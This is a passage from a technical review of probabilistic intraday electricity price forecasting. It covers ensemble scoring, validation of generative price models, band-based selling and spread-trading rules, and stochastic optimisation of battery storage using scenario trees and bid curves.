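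A forecaster can separate the two effects by shuffling the prices within each time step of an ensemble and scoring it again. Shuffling leaves the marginals unchanged, so any increase in the energy score measures how much the ensemble's dependence contributes. If the score barely changes or falls, the dependence adds nothing useful.

Ziel and Berk propose a more formal solution, which scores the marginals and the copula separately and multiplies the results. They multiply rather than add because the marginal score is in euros and the copula score has no unit. To score the copula, they first convert observed prices to PIT values, then replace these with their ranks over the whole test period, because PIT values are misleading if the marginals are wrong. Averaging each score over all days before multiplying is safest, because a daily product of two proper scores isn't necessarily proper.

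### Is the difference more than luck?

A lower average score may come from a few lucky days. The Diebold-Mariano test starts with the difference $d_i$ between two models' scores on each test day $i$ and compares the average difference with its standard error:

$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of days, and $\hat V$ is the variance of the daily differences, adjusted for any correlation between one day and the next. Values of the statistic beyond about ±2 are unlikely if the two models are equally good.

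Suppose one model leads by 0.5 points on average and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 5. If the days are independent, the test statistic is 1.4 after 200 days, which is inconclusive, and 3.4 after 1,173. If the differences instead have a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next, 0.09 at two days, and so on, the statistic after 1,173 days falls to 2.5.

In electricity forecasting, the 24 delivery hours of a day share the same weather and news, so counting them as separate observations would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Narajewski and Ziel therefore add up the scores for all 24 hours and run the test on daily totals.

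When many models are compared, some differences will appear significant by chance. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and if all were equally good, about three pairs would still appear significantly different at the 5% level. The test also does not measure whether either model is well calibrated.

### Rank histograms and prediction bands

Scores can show that one ensemble is better than another, but not what is wrong with either. A multivariate rank histogram can help identify the problem. The forecaster chooses a number that summarises a path, calculates it for every simulated path and for the observed one, and records the observed value's rank, breaking ties at random. If the ensembles are right, every rank is equally likely, and the histogram over many days is flat.

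The choice of summary determines which errors show up. The gap between the highest and lowest price is 10 in both of ensemble B's paths and 0 in the observed path, so the observed gap ranks lowest. One such day is not evidence of an error, but if the observed gap ranks low on most days, the simulated paths move around too much. Other useful summaries are the largest single change, the time of the highest price and the number of times the price changes direction.

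A common general-purpose choice is to rank each path's price at every time step and average these ranks over the path. If the simulated prices are too weakly dependent across time steps, high and low ranks cancel out within each simulated path, while the observed path stays high or low throughout. The observed path's average rank is therefore often extreme, so the histogram is U-shaped. Marginals that are too narrow produce the same shape, which is another reason to check them first.

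A calibrated upper prediction band with 90% simultaneous coverage should lie above the entire observed path on about 90% of test days. A path that crosses the band at even one step counts as a failure. With 200 independent test days, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 2 percentage points.

If a band's coverage is too low, the forecaster can look for the cause by testing the band on a second set of paths from the same model. If the band also contains too few of these new paths, the first ensemble was too small or the method of building the band is faulty. If it contains the right share of them but too few observed paths, the model is wrong.

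### Do the paths behave like real prices?

Realism checks compare specific features of simulated and observed paths:

- **Jumps and extremes:** how often the price changes by more than, say, 50 euros in one step, and how high or low it goes.
- **Volatility clustering:** the correlation between the sizes of successive changes, ignoring their signs.
- **Timing:** how volatility changes as delivery approaches.
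- **Fast and slow movements:** how much of the variation comes from brief fluctuations and how much from gradual drift. The power spectrum measures this.

In the German data of Narajewski and Ziel, the size of a five-minute price change depended most on the sizes of the previous three changes. A simulator that doesn't reproduce the late rise in volatility described earlier will understate the risk of waiting until the end.

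Cramer, Rydin Gorjão and colleagues (2022) tested four common or promising checks in *Validation Methods for Energy Time Series Scenarios From Deep Generative Models*. They trained a GAN, a Wasserstein GAN and a variational autoencoder on German solar output, wind output and intraday prices, with each day divided into 96 quarter-hours. They did not aim to find the best network.

**Price distribution.** Both GANs missed the rare price spikes. This was clear on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes small probabilities visible, but on an ordinary plot their prices seemed to match the real ones. A plot of daily average prices showed that the autoencoder also produced too few very expensive and very cheap days.

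**Autocorrelation.** Many studies pick three or four real days, search the generated set for the days with the most similar autocorrelation, and treat a good match as proof of quality. This comparison ignores nearly all the generated days, including the worst. Similar autocorrelation also isn't strong evidence, since a wind day in the study had nearly the same autocorrelation as a price day.

**Power spectrum.** Researchers usually calculate a spectrum by joining generated days end to end, but the joins create movements that the network never learned. The spectrum is therefore meaningful only for periods well below the length of a path, and Cramer and colleagues shade everything above 12 hours as unreliable. The GAN's price spectra looked good even though the price spikes were missing.

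**Multifractal analysis.** This method did reveal the missing bursts. It divides a series into segments of length $s$, removes the trend from each (after converting the series to a running total), and measures the remaining variance $F^2(v,s)$ in segment $v$. It then averages over the $N_s$ segments with different powers $q$:

$$F_q(s)=\left(\frac1{N_s}\sum_v\big[F^2(v,s)\big]^{q/2}\right)^{1/q}.$$

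A high power $q$ gives more weight to the most turbulent segments. Suppose one series has a variance of 1 in each of four segments, and another has variances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7. With $q=2$ both series give 1, but with $q=10$ the second gives 1.7. The Wasserstein GAN and the ordinary GAN matched real prices at $q=2$ but not at higher powers.

The generally good results for the distribution and the spectrum are partly circular, because Cramer and colleagues used those two plots to choose which version of each network to keep. All four checks also rely on someone inspecting curves by eye, which the researchers identify as a weakness.

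A simple simulation can replace this visual judgement with a number. The forecaster draws one path at random from each test day's ensemble to form an artificial test period, then counts the large jumps in it. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range of counts to compare with the real one. If the real test period had 14 large jumps and 99% of the artificial ones had six or fewer, the model produces too few. Because each path comes from that day's forecast, the method also works for ensembles that change with the weather.

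### The best of 10,000 paths

In *Long-Range Dependence in Financial Markets*, He and Rachev (2026) tested Quant GAN, a network designed for financial returns. They trained it separately on nine share indices and funds, using daily prices from September 2011 to December 2025, and generated 10,000 paths for each. For their main comparison, they chose the generated path closest to the real price series.

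A close match chosen this way is weak evidence. A path that goes up or down at random has a 1 in 8,192 chance of matching the direction of 13 moves, so among 10,000 such paths, at least one will probably match all 13. The other 9,999 paths could be useless without affecting the result. Choosing by eye is worse, since the standard can shift from one path to the next.

The selected path can also make a generator look worse than it is. He and Rachev note that their chosen paths smooth over events such as the market crash of early 2020. But the network had no information about when a crash would happen, so even a perfect generator would almost never place one in the right month. A fair test would compare the number and size of crashes rather than their dates.

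The researchers also compared the selected path with simpler generators. The table shows averages over the nine series, and lower is better.

| Generator | Gap between return distributions (× 1,000) | Error in volatility clustering | Error in Hurst exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quant GAN | 1.09 | 0.152 | 0.102 |
| ARMA-GARCH | 1.84 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Independent normal returns | 2.51 | 0.163 | 0.030 |
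| Past returns drawn one day at a time | 0.42 | 0.162 | 0.040 |
| Past returns drawn in 20-day blocks | 0.61 | 0.097 | 0.032 |

The Hurst exponent describes how far a series of returns tends to drift as the period gets longer. It is 0.5 if returns have no memory, higher if moves tend to continue, and lower if they tend to reverse. The GAN reproduced the distribution of returns better than the two models with normal shocks, but it reproduced volatility clustering almost as poorly as independent returns do.

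He and Rachev then estimated the exponent for all 10,000 paths of each series, which avoids the selection problem. The median was below the real value for all nine series. For a US oil fund, the real exponent was 0.616, while 90% of the generated paths had values between 0.381 and 0.453.

The researchers conclude that the network fails to learn long memory. The table suggests a more specific problem, because the exponents for independent normal returns, which have no memory, came much closer to the real ones than the network's did. The network's exponents are below 0.5 for all nine series, so it seems to have added reversals that the real series lack. A trader who tested buying after every fall on these paths would find a profit, most of which would not exist in the real market.

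### Copied paths and classifier tests

A network that has memorised its training paths may score well on realism measures. In the table, for example, drawing past returns one day at a time matches the real distribution most closely because it reuses the same returns.

To detect memorised paths, the forecaster measures the distance from each generated path to the nearest training path, then does the same for real paths from a later period. If the generated paths are much closer to the training data than the later real paths are, the network is copying. The distances are best measured on price changes, because differences in price level could hide a copied shape. Historical simulation copies deliberately, but a network that copies gives the false impression that it has produced thousands of new possibilities.

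A classifier test can reveal differences between real and simulated paths, including ones nobody thought to check. The forecaster takes the real path and one simulated path from each day, trains a classifier on some of the days to tell them apart, and tests it on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. With 400 test paths, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so 58% accuracy would be clear evidence of a difference.

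A classifier can have high accuracy even when the generated paths have no serious fault. In the study by Cramer and colleagues, real data had two or three decimal places and generated data had more, and the multifractal analysis detected this difference. A classifier could detect it too, so the forecaster should round both sets of prices in the same way. Low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak or had too few examples. The forecaster can check for this by testing the classifier on paths with a known fault, such as shuffled time steps.

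The classifier should also receive the market data available when the forecast began. Without them, it can't detect paths that are realistic but wrong for the day, such as a real path from a random past day that starts at 40 euros when the price is now 80. The CRPS and the energy score would penalise such paths.

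## Choosing when to buy or sell from an ensemble

A trader needs a rule for turning an ensemble into a trade. The simplest case is a producer who must sell one unit of electricity at one of the $H$ time steps. A spread trader instead buys one unit and sells one, in either order, and keeps the difference. Chen and colleagues test rules for the producer, and Puć and Janczura test rules for both. Both groups assume that trades cost nothing and are too small to move the price.

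### Five rules for a single sale

- **Highest mean:** average the paths at each step and sell at the step with the highest average.
- **Highest median:** do the same with the median.
- **Majority vote:** find the step at which each path peaks and sell at the step that comes up most often.
- **Upper band:** build an upper prediction band and sell at the step where it is highest.
- **Lower band:** build a lower prediction band and sell at the step where it is highest.

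An upper band with 80% simultaneous coverage takes three operations:

1. Find the highest price on each path.
2. Remove the path with the highest peak, then the next, until 80% of the paths are left.
3. At each step, take the highest price among the remaining paths.

For a lower band, the forecaster removes the paths with the lowest troughs and takes the lowest remaining price at each step. The table applies all five rules to an ensemble of five paths.

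| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Best or chosen step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 50 | 52 | 45 | 2 |
| Path B | 50 | 51 | 46 | 2 |
| Path C | 49 | 47 | 60 | 3 |
| Path D | 51 | 44 | 62 | 3 |
| Path E | 50 | 53 | 40 | 2 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 3 |
| Median | 50 | 51 | 46 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 0 votes | 3 votes | 2 votes | 2 |
| 80% upper band (without D) | 50 | 53 | 60 | 3 |
| 80% lower band (without E) | 49 | 44 | 45 | 1 |

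The rules disagree because the mean rule maximises expected revenue, while the median rule maximises the price that the seller has an even chance of reaching. The median doesn't depend on how far above or below it the other prices lie, so the median rule selects step 2 even though step 3 pays at least 60 euros in two of the five paths.

Majority vote maximises the chance of selling at the highest price, but it treats missing that price by one cent the same as missing it by 18 euros. It also favours the two ends of the horizon. If ten prices follow a random walk with symmetric changes, every step has the same expected price, but the first and last each have an 18.5% chance of being the highest, compared with about 7% for a step in the middle. Chen and colleagues found that the last subperiod most often had the highest price, but that alone doesn't show that waiting to sell earns more on average.

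Using the lower band to choose when to sell maximises a floor that the price should stay at or above with 80% probability. The band is stricter than a single sale needs, because it must hold at every step and the seller cares about the price at only one. Four of the five paths are at or above 50 at step 1, 47 at step 2 and 45 at step 3. Choosing the highest of these values also favours step 1, gives a higher floor than the band does, and requires only the marginal distributions.

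Choosing by the upper band favours steps where the price could be high, regardless of how low it could be, so it tends to select the most uncertain step, often the last. Chen and colleagues therefore call the upper band the risk-seeking choice and the lower band the risk-averse one.

These labels are inaccurate when the coverage is low. At 20% coverage, only one of the five paths is left. The upper band is path B, which has the lowest peak, and the rule chooses step 2. The lower band is path C, which has the highest trough, so the rule labelled cautious chooses step 3, where the price could be anything from 40 to 62.

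Puć and Janczura found that the best coverages for a seller were at the edges of the range they searched, 5% for upper bands and 95% for lower bands. They interpret this as the search offsetting how risky or cautious each rule is. That makes sense for the upper band, but a 95% lower band is the most cautious one they tried.

### When the means are enough

A risk-neutral producer who must fix the selling time in advance needs only the mean price at each step. Splitting the sale over several steps can't earn more on average than selling everything at the step with the highest mean, because the expected price received is a weighted average of the means.

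For a risk-averse producer who splits the sale, the dependence between steps matters too. In the example, selling everything at step 3 gives revenue a standard deviation of 8.8 euros. Selling half at step 2 and half at step 3 reduces it to 2.8, because the price at step 3 is high in exactly the paths where the price at step 2 is low. If the two prices were independent, the standard deviation would be 4.7. The split also lowers expected revenue from 50.6 to 50.0.

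Uncertain volumes also complicate the decision. Marcjasz and colleagues simulate wind producers who sell when the updated wind forecast exceeds what they sold the day before and buy when it falls short. If other wind farms have a surplus at the same time, the producer has the most to sell when prices are low, so expected revenue depends on how volume and price move together.

Puć and Janczura have the spread trader buy at the lowest point of the median path and sell at the highest, in either order. In the example, the medians are 50, 51 and 46, so the trader sells at step 2 and buys back at step 3, for a predicted gain of 5 euros. A trader using the means would do the opposite. The median trade makes money in three of the five paths, but it loses 13 euros in path C and 18 in path D, so its average result across all five is a loss of 1.2 euros.

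A trader who fixes the buying and selling times in advance can calculate the expected gain from the mean prices alone. The chance and size of a loss depend on both prices together, so estimating them requires price paths.

Puć and Janczura also use bands for spread trading. Their risk-seeking trader buys where the lower band is lowest and sells where the upper band is highest. Their risk-averse trader buys where the lower band is highest and sells where the upper band is lowest, which seems to be the wrong way round. If the price will be between 45 and 55 euros at step 1 and between 60 and 65 at step 2, a cautious trader would buy first and gain at least 5 euros. A trader following the rule as worded would sell first and lose at least 5. The cautious rule would be to buy where the *upper* band is lowest and sell where the *lower* band is highest.

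### A band as a price trigger

Serafin and colleagues use bands differently. In their strategy, the band sets a price level for each step, and a price above that level signals a good moment to sell. Marcjasz and colleagues describe how this works in practice:

1. At the start of each 15-minute subperiod, the producer places a limit order, an offer to sell at no less than a stated price. That price is the upper band's value for the subperiod.
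2. If the order fills, the sale is complete. Otherwise, the producer replaces it with an order at the next value.
3. If no order fills, the producer sells at the average price of the last subperiod.

A buyer does the same with the lower band. Suppose the 80% upper band is (50, 53, 60), as in the example, and the observed prices are 49, 54 and 50. The first order doesn't fill, the second does, and the producer gets at least 53 euros. A producer who had committed to selling at step 3, where the band is highest, would have received 50.

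The trigger responds to prices, so it uses the band's simultaneous coverage. If an 80% band is calibrated, the price stays below it throughout on about 80% of days, and the producer sells at the last moment on those days. A 40% band would trigger a sale on about 60% of days.

Backtests on average prices only approximate this strategy, because a limit order can fill on a brief spike even if the subperiod's average price stays below the limit.

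A more basic problem is that an upper band usually rises over time, because uncertainty grows with the horizon, while the best limit often falls. The producer then demands more and more as the remaining chances run out. Suppose three prices are independent and uniform between 40 and 60 euros, and the producer must accept any price at step 3. The best limit at step 2 is 50, the expected price at step 3. At step 1 it is 52.5, the expected revenue from continuing. With these limits, the producer earns 53.9 euros on average. An 80% band is flat in this case, at about 58.6, and a producer who sells only above it before the last step earns 51.3 on average.

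A trigger can raise average revenue only if prices tend to fall back after crossing it, which they would not do in a perfectly efficient market.

### Updating the plan as prices arrive

A producer can also keep a planned selling time and revise it during trading. Puć and Janczura do this with the path reweighting introduced in the section on resampling. In the exponential version, after $\tau$ steps, they measure how far path $m$ has been from the observed prices,

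$$D_m=\sqrt{\sum_{u=1}^{\tau}w_u\big(y(u)-\hat y^{(m)}(u)\big)^2},\qquad w_u\propto e^{-\lambda(\tau-u)},$$

and give it a weight proportional to

$$K_m=\exp\!\big(-A_\tau D_m^{\,p}\big).$$

The factor $A_\tau$ is the average absolute error of the original median path so far, with a minimum of 0.01 euros. If the median has been almost exactly right, all paths keep nearly equal weights.

The memory parameter $\lambda$ controls how quickly old prices lose influence. With five-minute steps, a price's influence halves in about 10 minutes when $\lambda=0.35$ and in about 70 minutes when $\lambda=0.05$. The shape parameter $p$ controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. If $A_\tau=1$, a path at a distance of 1 euro gets 2.7 times the weight of a path at 4 euros when $p=0.5$, and about 3.3 million times the weight when $p=2$.

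Suppose the first observed price in the five-path example is 52 and $p=1$. The original median was 50, so $A_\tau=2$. Path D is 1 euro away, paths A, B and E are 2 away, and path C is 3 away. Path D gets 70% of the weight, paths A, B and E get 9.5% each, and path C gets 1.3%. The weighted medians for steps 2 and 3 are now 44 and 62, so the producer who had planned to sell at step 2 would now prefer step 3. But the effective number of paths falls from five to 1.9, and the new plan relies almost entirely on path D.

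To avoid constantly changing plans, the trader switches only if the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold $\eta$. Puć and Janczura consider four thresholds, all based on the original forecast's errors so far: three standard deviations, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the interquartile range, and the mean absolute error. After a single error, the threshold is the size of that error. Here it is 2 euros, and the predicted improvement of 18 euros exceeds it.

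A spread trader applies the same test when reconsidering both times before the first trade, when considering an early exit, and when deciding whether to postpone the planned exit. One weakness is that the first three thresholds measure only the variation in the errors. If every price so far has been 5 euros above the forecast, all three thresholds are zero, and any predicted improvement, however small, causes a switch.

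Puć and Janczura chose the values of $p$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ that gave the best Sortino ratio (total profit divided by downside risk) on 182 days in 2019, and kept them fixed for the 2020 test. The article says the ratio was minimised, but presumably means maximised. The seller usually did best with a high $p$ and a long memory, while a low $p$ and a short memory usually worked best for the spread trader.

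These settings may not work in a more volatile market, because the formula depends on the size of errors in euros. With $p=1$, tripling every error multiplies the exponent by nine, which can put nearly all the weight on one path. Dividing all errors by their typical size would avoid this.

Rerunning the forecast has two advantages over reweighting. It can use news about wind, power plants and neighbouring hours, whereas reweighting uses only the product's own price. It can also start every new path from the current price. If the first price in the example were 80 euros, reweighting would give path D all the weight and predict a fall to 44 at the next step. A simple fix is to add each path's remaining changes to the current price, so that path D would go from 80 to 73 and then to 91.

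Reweighting helps traders who buy their forecasts. It is also fast, but so is drawing a new naive ensemble from the latest price. Puć and Janczura compare reweighting with keeping the original plan, not with a fresh forecast, so how much traders lose by not rerunning the model is unknown.

### Selection, trading costs and small predicted gains

The coverage level that performs best in a backtest owes part of its advantage to luck. If 19 levels from 5% to 95% were equally good and their results varied independently, the best would still look about 1.8 standard errors better than average. Neighbouring levels give similar results, so the advantage due to luck is smaller in practice, but it grows when the researcher also tries several models and both bands.

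Chen and colleagues show results for a range of levels and point out that a real trader must choose one beforehand. Marcjasz and colleagues choose the level that earned the most over the previous 91 days, separately for buying and selling, and update it as the window moves. In the one grid zone where they checked, this method earned nearly as much as the level that turned out to be best.

Selection can still bias the results when the settings are fixed beforehand. Puć and Janczura tested 45 combinations of forecast, rule and updating method for each type of trader, then highlighted those that did best in that same test year. A fair estimate of the best combination's profit would need another year of data.

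Average prices also don't show trading costs. An order book has a best bid, the highest price a buyer offers, and a higher best ask, the lowest price a seller accepts. A trader who wants to deal immediately sells at the bid and buys at the ask, so buying and then selling the same amount costs the gap between them. Larger orders also use up the best offers. In an example from Hirsch and colleagues, a buyer of 29 megawatts gets 22 at 37 euros and the other 7 at 45, for an average of 38.9 euros. The next buyer then faces a best ask of 45.

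*Optimal Execution in Intraday Energy Markets under Hawkes Processes with Transient Impact* (Chatziandreou and Karbach, 2025) models this effect for the German market. Part of the effect is permanent, and the rest fades exponentially. A large seller should therefore spread the volume over time, even if one step has the highest expected price. Suppose each megawatt sold lowers the price by 0.05 euros. Selling 100 megawatts at once then costs an average of 2.5 euros per megawatt. Ten equal sales cost only 0.25 euros per megawatt if the price recovers fully between them, but any permanent effect reduces the saving.

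Timing affects these costs too. Chatziandreou and Karbach find that trading activity drops sharply in the final hour, when cross-border trading ends. A rule that often selects the last step may therefore send large orders into a thinner market. *Battery valuation on electricity intraday markets with liquidity costs* (2024) reports that ignoring such costs can cause high losses when an operator trades for many batteries, based on a backtest on French and German order books.

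Even without costs, small predicted gains are unreliable. In the five-path example, the mean price is 0.6 euros higher at step 3 than at step 1, but the standard error of this difference is 4.4 euros because there are so few paths. Adding paths reduces this error but doesn't remove errors in the model, and choosing the highest of many uncertain means exaggerates the gain. If 31 steps have the same true mean and independent forecast errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 euros, the best step will look about 1 euro better than average and about 2 euros better than the worst.

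Some models of intraday trading leave out predictable price changes. *An optimal trading problem in intraday electricity markets* (2015) assumes that, apart from the effect of trades, the expected future price equals the current price, because drift over a few hours is often small enough to ignore.

A spread trader should therefore trade only when the predicted gain exceeds the costs plus a margin for error. Puć and Janczura's threshold applies only to changes of plan, so their trader opens a position for every delivery period, however small the predicted spread. To set the margin, a trader can group past forecasts by predicted gain and compare each group with what the trades earned. If trades with a predicted gain of 2 euros typically earned 50 cents before costs, and a round trip costs 1 euro, those trades lose money.

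## Optimising storage over many price paths

Finding the best battery schedule for one known price path is easy. With many possible paths, the schedule must not depend on prices not yet known.

### The battery problem on one path

At step $t$, the battery holds energy $e_t$, and the operator buys $c_t$ megawatt-hours or sells $d_t$. The stored energy changes by

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta_c c_t - \frac{d_t}{\eta_d}, \qquad 0\le e_t\le E, \qquad 0\le c_t,d_t\le P,$$

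where $\eta_c$ and $\eta_d$ are the charging and discharging efficiencies, $E$ is the capacity and $P$ is the most the battery can charge or discharge in one step. If each megawatt-hour sold causes wear worth $k$ euros, the profit on a price path $y$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[y(t)(d_t-c_t)-k\,d_t\big].$$

If charging and discharging are each 95% efficient, every megawatt-hour bought leaves about 0.90 MWh to sell. Energy bought at 40 euros per MWh must therefore sell for more than 44.3 euros per MWh, plus the cost of wear, to make a profit.

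This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, but when prices are negative, the program can profit by charging and discharging at the same time, which a real battery can't do. At −50 euros per megawatt-hour, for example, it can receive 50 euros for buying 1 megawatt-hour and pay 45 euros to sell 0.90 back, gaining about 5 euros before wear. A yes-or-no variable at each step prevents this but slows the calculation. Chancelier, De Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Operation and Valuation of Electricity Storages in Intraday Markets*, prove that the variable is unnecessary if the buying price is at least the selling price times the round-trip efficiency. This always holds when prices are positive.

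The program also needs a value for energy left in storage at the end. Without one, it sells everything by the last step whenever the price covers the cost of wear.

### Why optimising each path separately fails

Suppose the battery holds one unit of energy. The price is 50 euros today and will be 30 or 70 tomorrow, with equal probability. If a program optimises each path separately, it sells today on the low path and tomorrow on the high path. Its average revenue is (50 + 70)/2 = 60 euros.

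The operator cannot earn this, because they must choose today without knowing which path will occur. Selling today brings 50 euros, and waiting also brings 50 on average. The extra 10 euros is the value of perfect information about tomorrow's price.

An operator who treats the 60 euros as a forecast will overvalue the battery. The average from optimising each path separately is useful only as an upper limit.

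### Two-stage and multistage programs

A two-stage stochastic program requires one decision now, the same on every path, and allows different decisions afterwards:

$$\max_{c_1,d_1}\; y(1)(d_1-c_1)-k\,d_1+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}Q\big(e_2,\hat y^{(m)}\big).$$

Here $y(1)$ is the known current price, and $Q$ is the best profit from the remaining steps of path $m$, starting with energy $e_2$. In the example, the program gives the correct value of the stored unit, 50 euros.

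This structure suits decisions where all the uncertainty is resolved at once, such as when an auction publishes all 24 prices together. If prices arrive one by one, the same mistake recurs one step later. Suppose the price is 55 euros today, 50 tomorrow, and 30 or 70 the day after with equal probability. The two-stage program values waiting at 60 euros, because it assumes the operator will know by tomorrow whether to sell at 50 or wait for 70. The operator therefore waits for an expected 50 euros instead of selling today for 55.

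A multistage program maximises average profit over the paths but restricts the decisions at every step. If two paths have had the same prices so far, the operator must do the same thing on both:

$$\big(c_t^{(m)},d_t^{(m)}\big)=\big(c_t^{(n)},d_t^{(n)}\big)\quad\text{if}\quad \hat y^{(m)}(s)=\hat y^{(n)}(s)\ \text{ for all } s\le t.$$

This requirement is called *non-anticipativity*. Applying it directly to an ensemble usually achieves little, because simulated paths almost never share exactly the same price. After the first step, every path has its own history, so the program can again base decisions on each path's future prices.

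### Scenario trees

A *scenario tree* solves this by grouping similar paths. The root is the present, and each branching point is a moment when the operator learns something. Each node $n$ has a probability $p_n$, equal to its share of the paths, and a price $\bar y_n$, the average over those paths. The program chooses one action per node:

$$\max\sum_n p_n\big[\bar y_n(d_n-c_n)-k\,d_n\big].$$

The battery limits apply along every branch, and each node starts with the energy left at its parent node. Paths that share a node also share the decision made there, so the tree enforces non-anticipativity automatically.

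A tree with three branches at each of 24 steps would have 282 billion endings, so practical trees branch rarely or keep only a few branches.

Grouping paths can also introduce errors. A node that averages prices of 30 and 70 to 50 hides the chance to sell at 70. Clustering paths by their whole course can cause the opposite error, separating them too early. Two paths with identical prices today can end up on different branches because their prices differ tomorrow, so the schedule again uses future information. A tree should branch only on information the operator will have by that step.

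### Using the value of stored energy instead of a tree

Dynamic programming avoids a large tree by calculating what stored energy is worth at each step. If a few numbers $\xi_t$ summarise everything relevant about future prices, the value of holding energy $e$ is

$$V_t(e,\xi_t)=\max_{c,d}\Big\{y(t)(d-c)-k\,d+E\big[V_{t+1}(e',\xi_{t+1})\mid\xi_t\big]\Big\},$$

where $e'$ is the energy left after the trade. The operator sells only if the price exceeds the value of keeping the energy.

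Chancelier and colleagues use stochastic dual dynamic programming, which approximates this value with straight lines and refines them along simulated paths. In their model, $\xi_t$ is the gap between the intraday and day-ahead prices. They estimate from 2024 French data that, on average, 48% of the gap remains after an hour. Their program optimises 24 hourly decisions in minutes on an ordinary computer.

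The method requires a price model with a compact summary of the past. Historical simulation and neural networks generate paths without such a summary, so the forecaster would first have to fit a simpler model to those paths.

### Reducing the number of paths

Scenario reduction replaces a large ensemble with a smaller one. *Fast forward selection* adds paths one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces

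$$\sum_i p_i\min_{j\in S}\big\lVert \hat y^{(i)}-\hat y^{(j)}\big\rVert,$$

the average distance from each original path to the nearest path in the selected set $S$. Each dropped path then gives its probability to its nearest selected path.

Suppose five equally likely prices are 40, 44, 50, 52 and 90 euros, and the forecaster wants to keep two. The method first picks 50, which has the smallest total distance to the other prices, and then 90. Each dropped price's probability is added to that of the nearest kept price, so 50 ends up with 80% and 90 with 20%. The average distance from the original prices to the nearest kept price is 3.6 euros. This is also the *Wasserstein distance* between the two ensembles, the average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

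The reduction raised the mean price from 55.2 to 58 euros. This error matters for a battery because mean prices largely determine when it trades. Replacing 50 with 46.5, the average of its group, restores the original mean.

Puć and Janczura's support vector regression gives each past day a weight. To choose paths, they rank the past error paths by these weights and add them in order until a rule based on the Wasserstein distance indicates that the distribution has settled. This cut the median set size from 456 historical paths to 87.

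In the earlier comparison of separate and chained forecasts, the smaller set improved the CRPS by 2.7% with separate models and worsened it by 1.8% with chained ones. The median path's error rose by 1.3% in both cases. Support vector regression gives zero weight to days it fits within a set tolerance, so ranking by weight favours days with larger errors. This may explain the improvement, because larger errors would widen an ensemble that in-sample errors had made too narrow. If so, rescaling the errors to correct the spread might work as well.

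### Do trees earn more?

Zarifis, Kordonis and Maragos (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Scenario Tree Generation for Multivariate Time Series Prediction*, build trees with TimeGrad for the New York battery problem from their earlier study. Each day, they build a new three-day tree as follows:

1. Draw many forecasts of the next day's prices.
2. Sort them into groups of similar days. Each group's average becomes a node, with a probability equal to its share of the forecasts.
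3. Keep the most probable nodes and rescale their probabilities.
4. Add each node's prices to the price history and repeat for the following day.

Over the same ten test months, the average monthly reward was 85.81 with the tree and 85.56 with the same number of ordinary TimeGrad paths. The tree gave the higher reward in six of the ten months. The difference of 0.25 in the averages has a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The earlier study reported a higher average, 86.96, for 100 ordinary paths.

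The planning horizon mattered more. With perfect three-day forecasts, the average reward was 88.93, compared with 94.26 with full knowledge of future prices. Looking only three days ahead therefore reduced the average reward by 5.3 points, and forecast errors reduced the tree's by another 3.1. A longer horizon, or a better estimate of the value of energy left in storage at the end of it, might help more than a better tree.

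In *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pavirani, Claessens and colleagues train a neural network to build the tree. The network assigns each path to one of six branches, and its reward is the battery's profit. They trained it with ten paths per forecast and tested it with up to 300, on 200 artificial price series of 120 steps. The program looked six steps ahead, and its objective penalised bad outcomes. The table shows average profits.

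| Input to the program | 10 paths | 50 paths | 100 paths | 300 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tree | 1,434 | 1,601 | 1,630 | 1,638 |
| Tree from backward reduction (drops the least representative paths) | 1,315 | 1,535 | 1,622 | 1,644 |
| Tree from forward selection | 1,295 | 1,459 | 1,460 | 1,467 |
| Paths assigned to branches at random | 1,301 | 1,472 | 1,551 | 1,624 |
| Mean of all paths | 1,235 | 1,489 | 1,592 | 1,615 |

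Profit with perfect foresight was 3,702. The learned tree's advantage was largest with few paths and had almost disappeared by 300. In the worst 10% of series, however, its average profit with 300 paths was still higher, at 678 compared with 585 for the mean forecast. The tree typically used only about two of its six branches.

Forward selection did worse than the mean forecast with 50 or more paths. Pavirani and colleagues suggest that it picks paths far from those already chosen. But standard forward selection picks the path that most reduces the average distance, so the result may be due to their implementation. A shift in the mean, as in the five-price example, could also have caused it.

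The test is also unusually favourable to every method, because the forecast paths came from the same process as the artificial prices. With real prices, the forecast model can be wrong, and using a tree doesn't correct its errors.

### Bids that respond to the price

An operator in a day-ahead auction can submit a bid curve, such as an offer to sell 2 megawatt-hours at 60 euros per megawatt-hour or more and another 3 at 90 or more. The curve is the same on every price path, so it is non-anticipative, but the amount sold still depends on the price.

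In *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, Yinjun-Wang and Udell (2026) optimise such curves over simulated paths. Moving a bid between two neighbouring simulated prices never changes the paths on which it is accepted, so they consider only the simulated prices as bids. With 200 paths, this cut the solution time from hours to seconds.

Their objective combines expected revenue with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. They simulated paths around the average daily price pattern at one Californian location in 2024, for a battery that stores 32 megawatt-hours and can sell 8 megawatt-hours per hour. With the battery initially empty, the risk-neutral strategy had an expected revenue of \$2,405 and lost an average of \$188 in the worst 5% of paths. Giving CVaR a weight of 30% lowered expected revenue by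 4.9%, to \$2,287, but turned the average loss in the worst paths into a gain of \$533.

These figures may be too high because the model limits stored energy only on average across paths. Suppose a battery holds 1 megawatt-hour, and the prices in two evening hours are either both 40 or both 80 euros per megawatt-hour, with equal probability. The model allows the operator to offer 1 megawatt-hour at 80 euros in each hour, because expected sales are only 1 megawatt-hour. But on the high-price path, the battery would have to sell 2 megawatt-hours. The model's expected revenue is 80 euros, but a real battery could earn only 60 on average. In the simulated Californian prices, neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.97, so several high-priced offers will often be accepted together. Applying the battery limits on each path would fix this.

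### When point forecasts are enough

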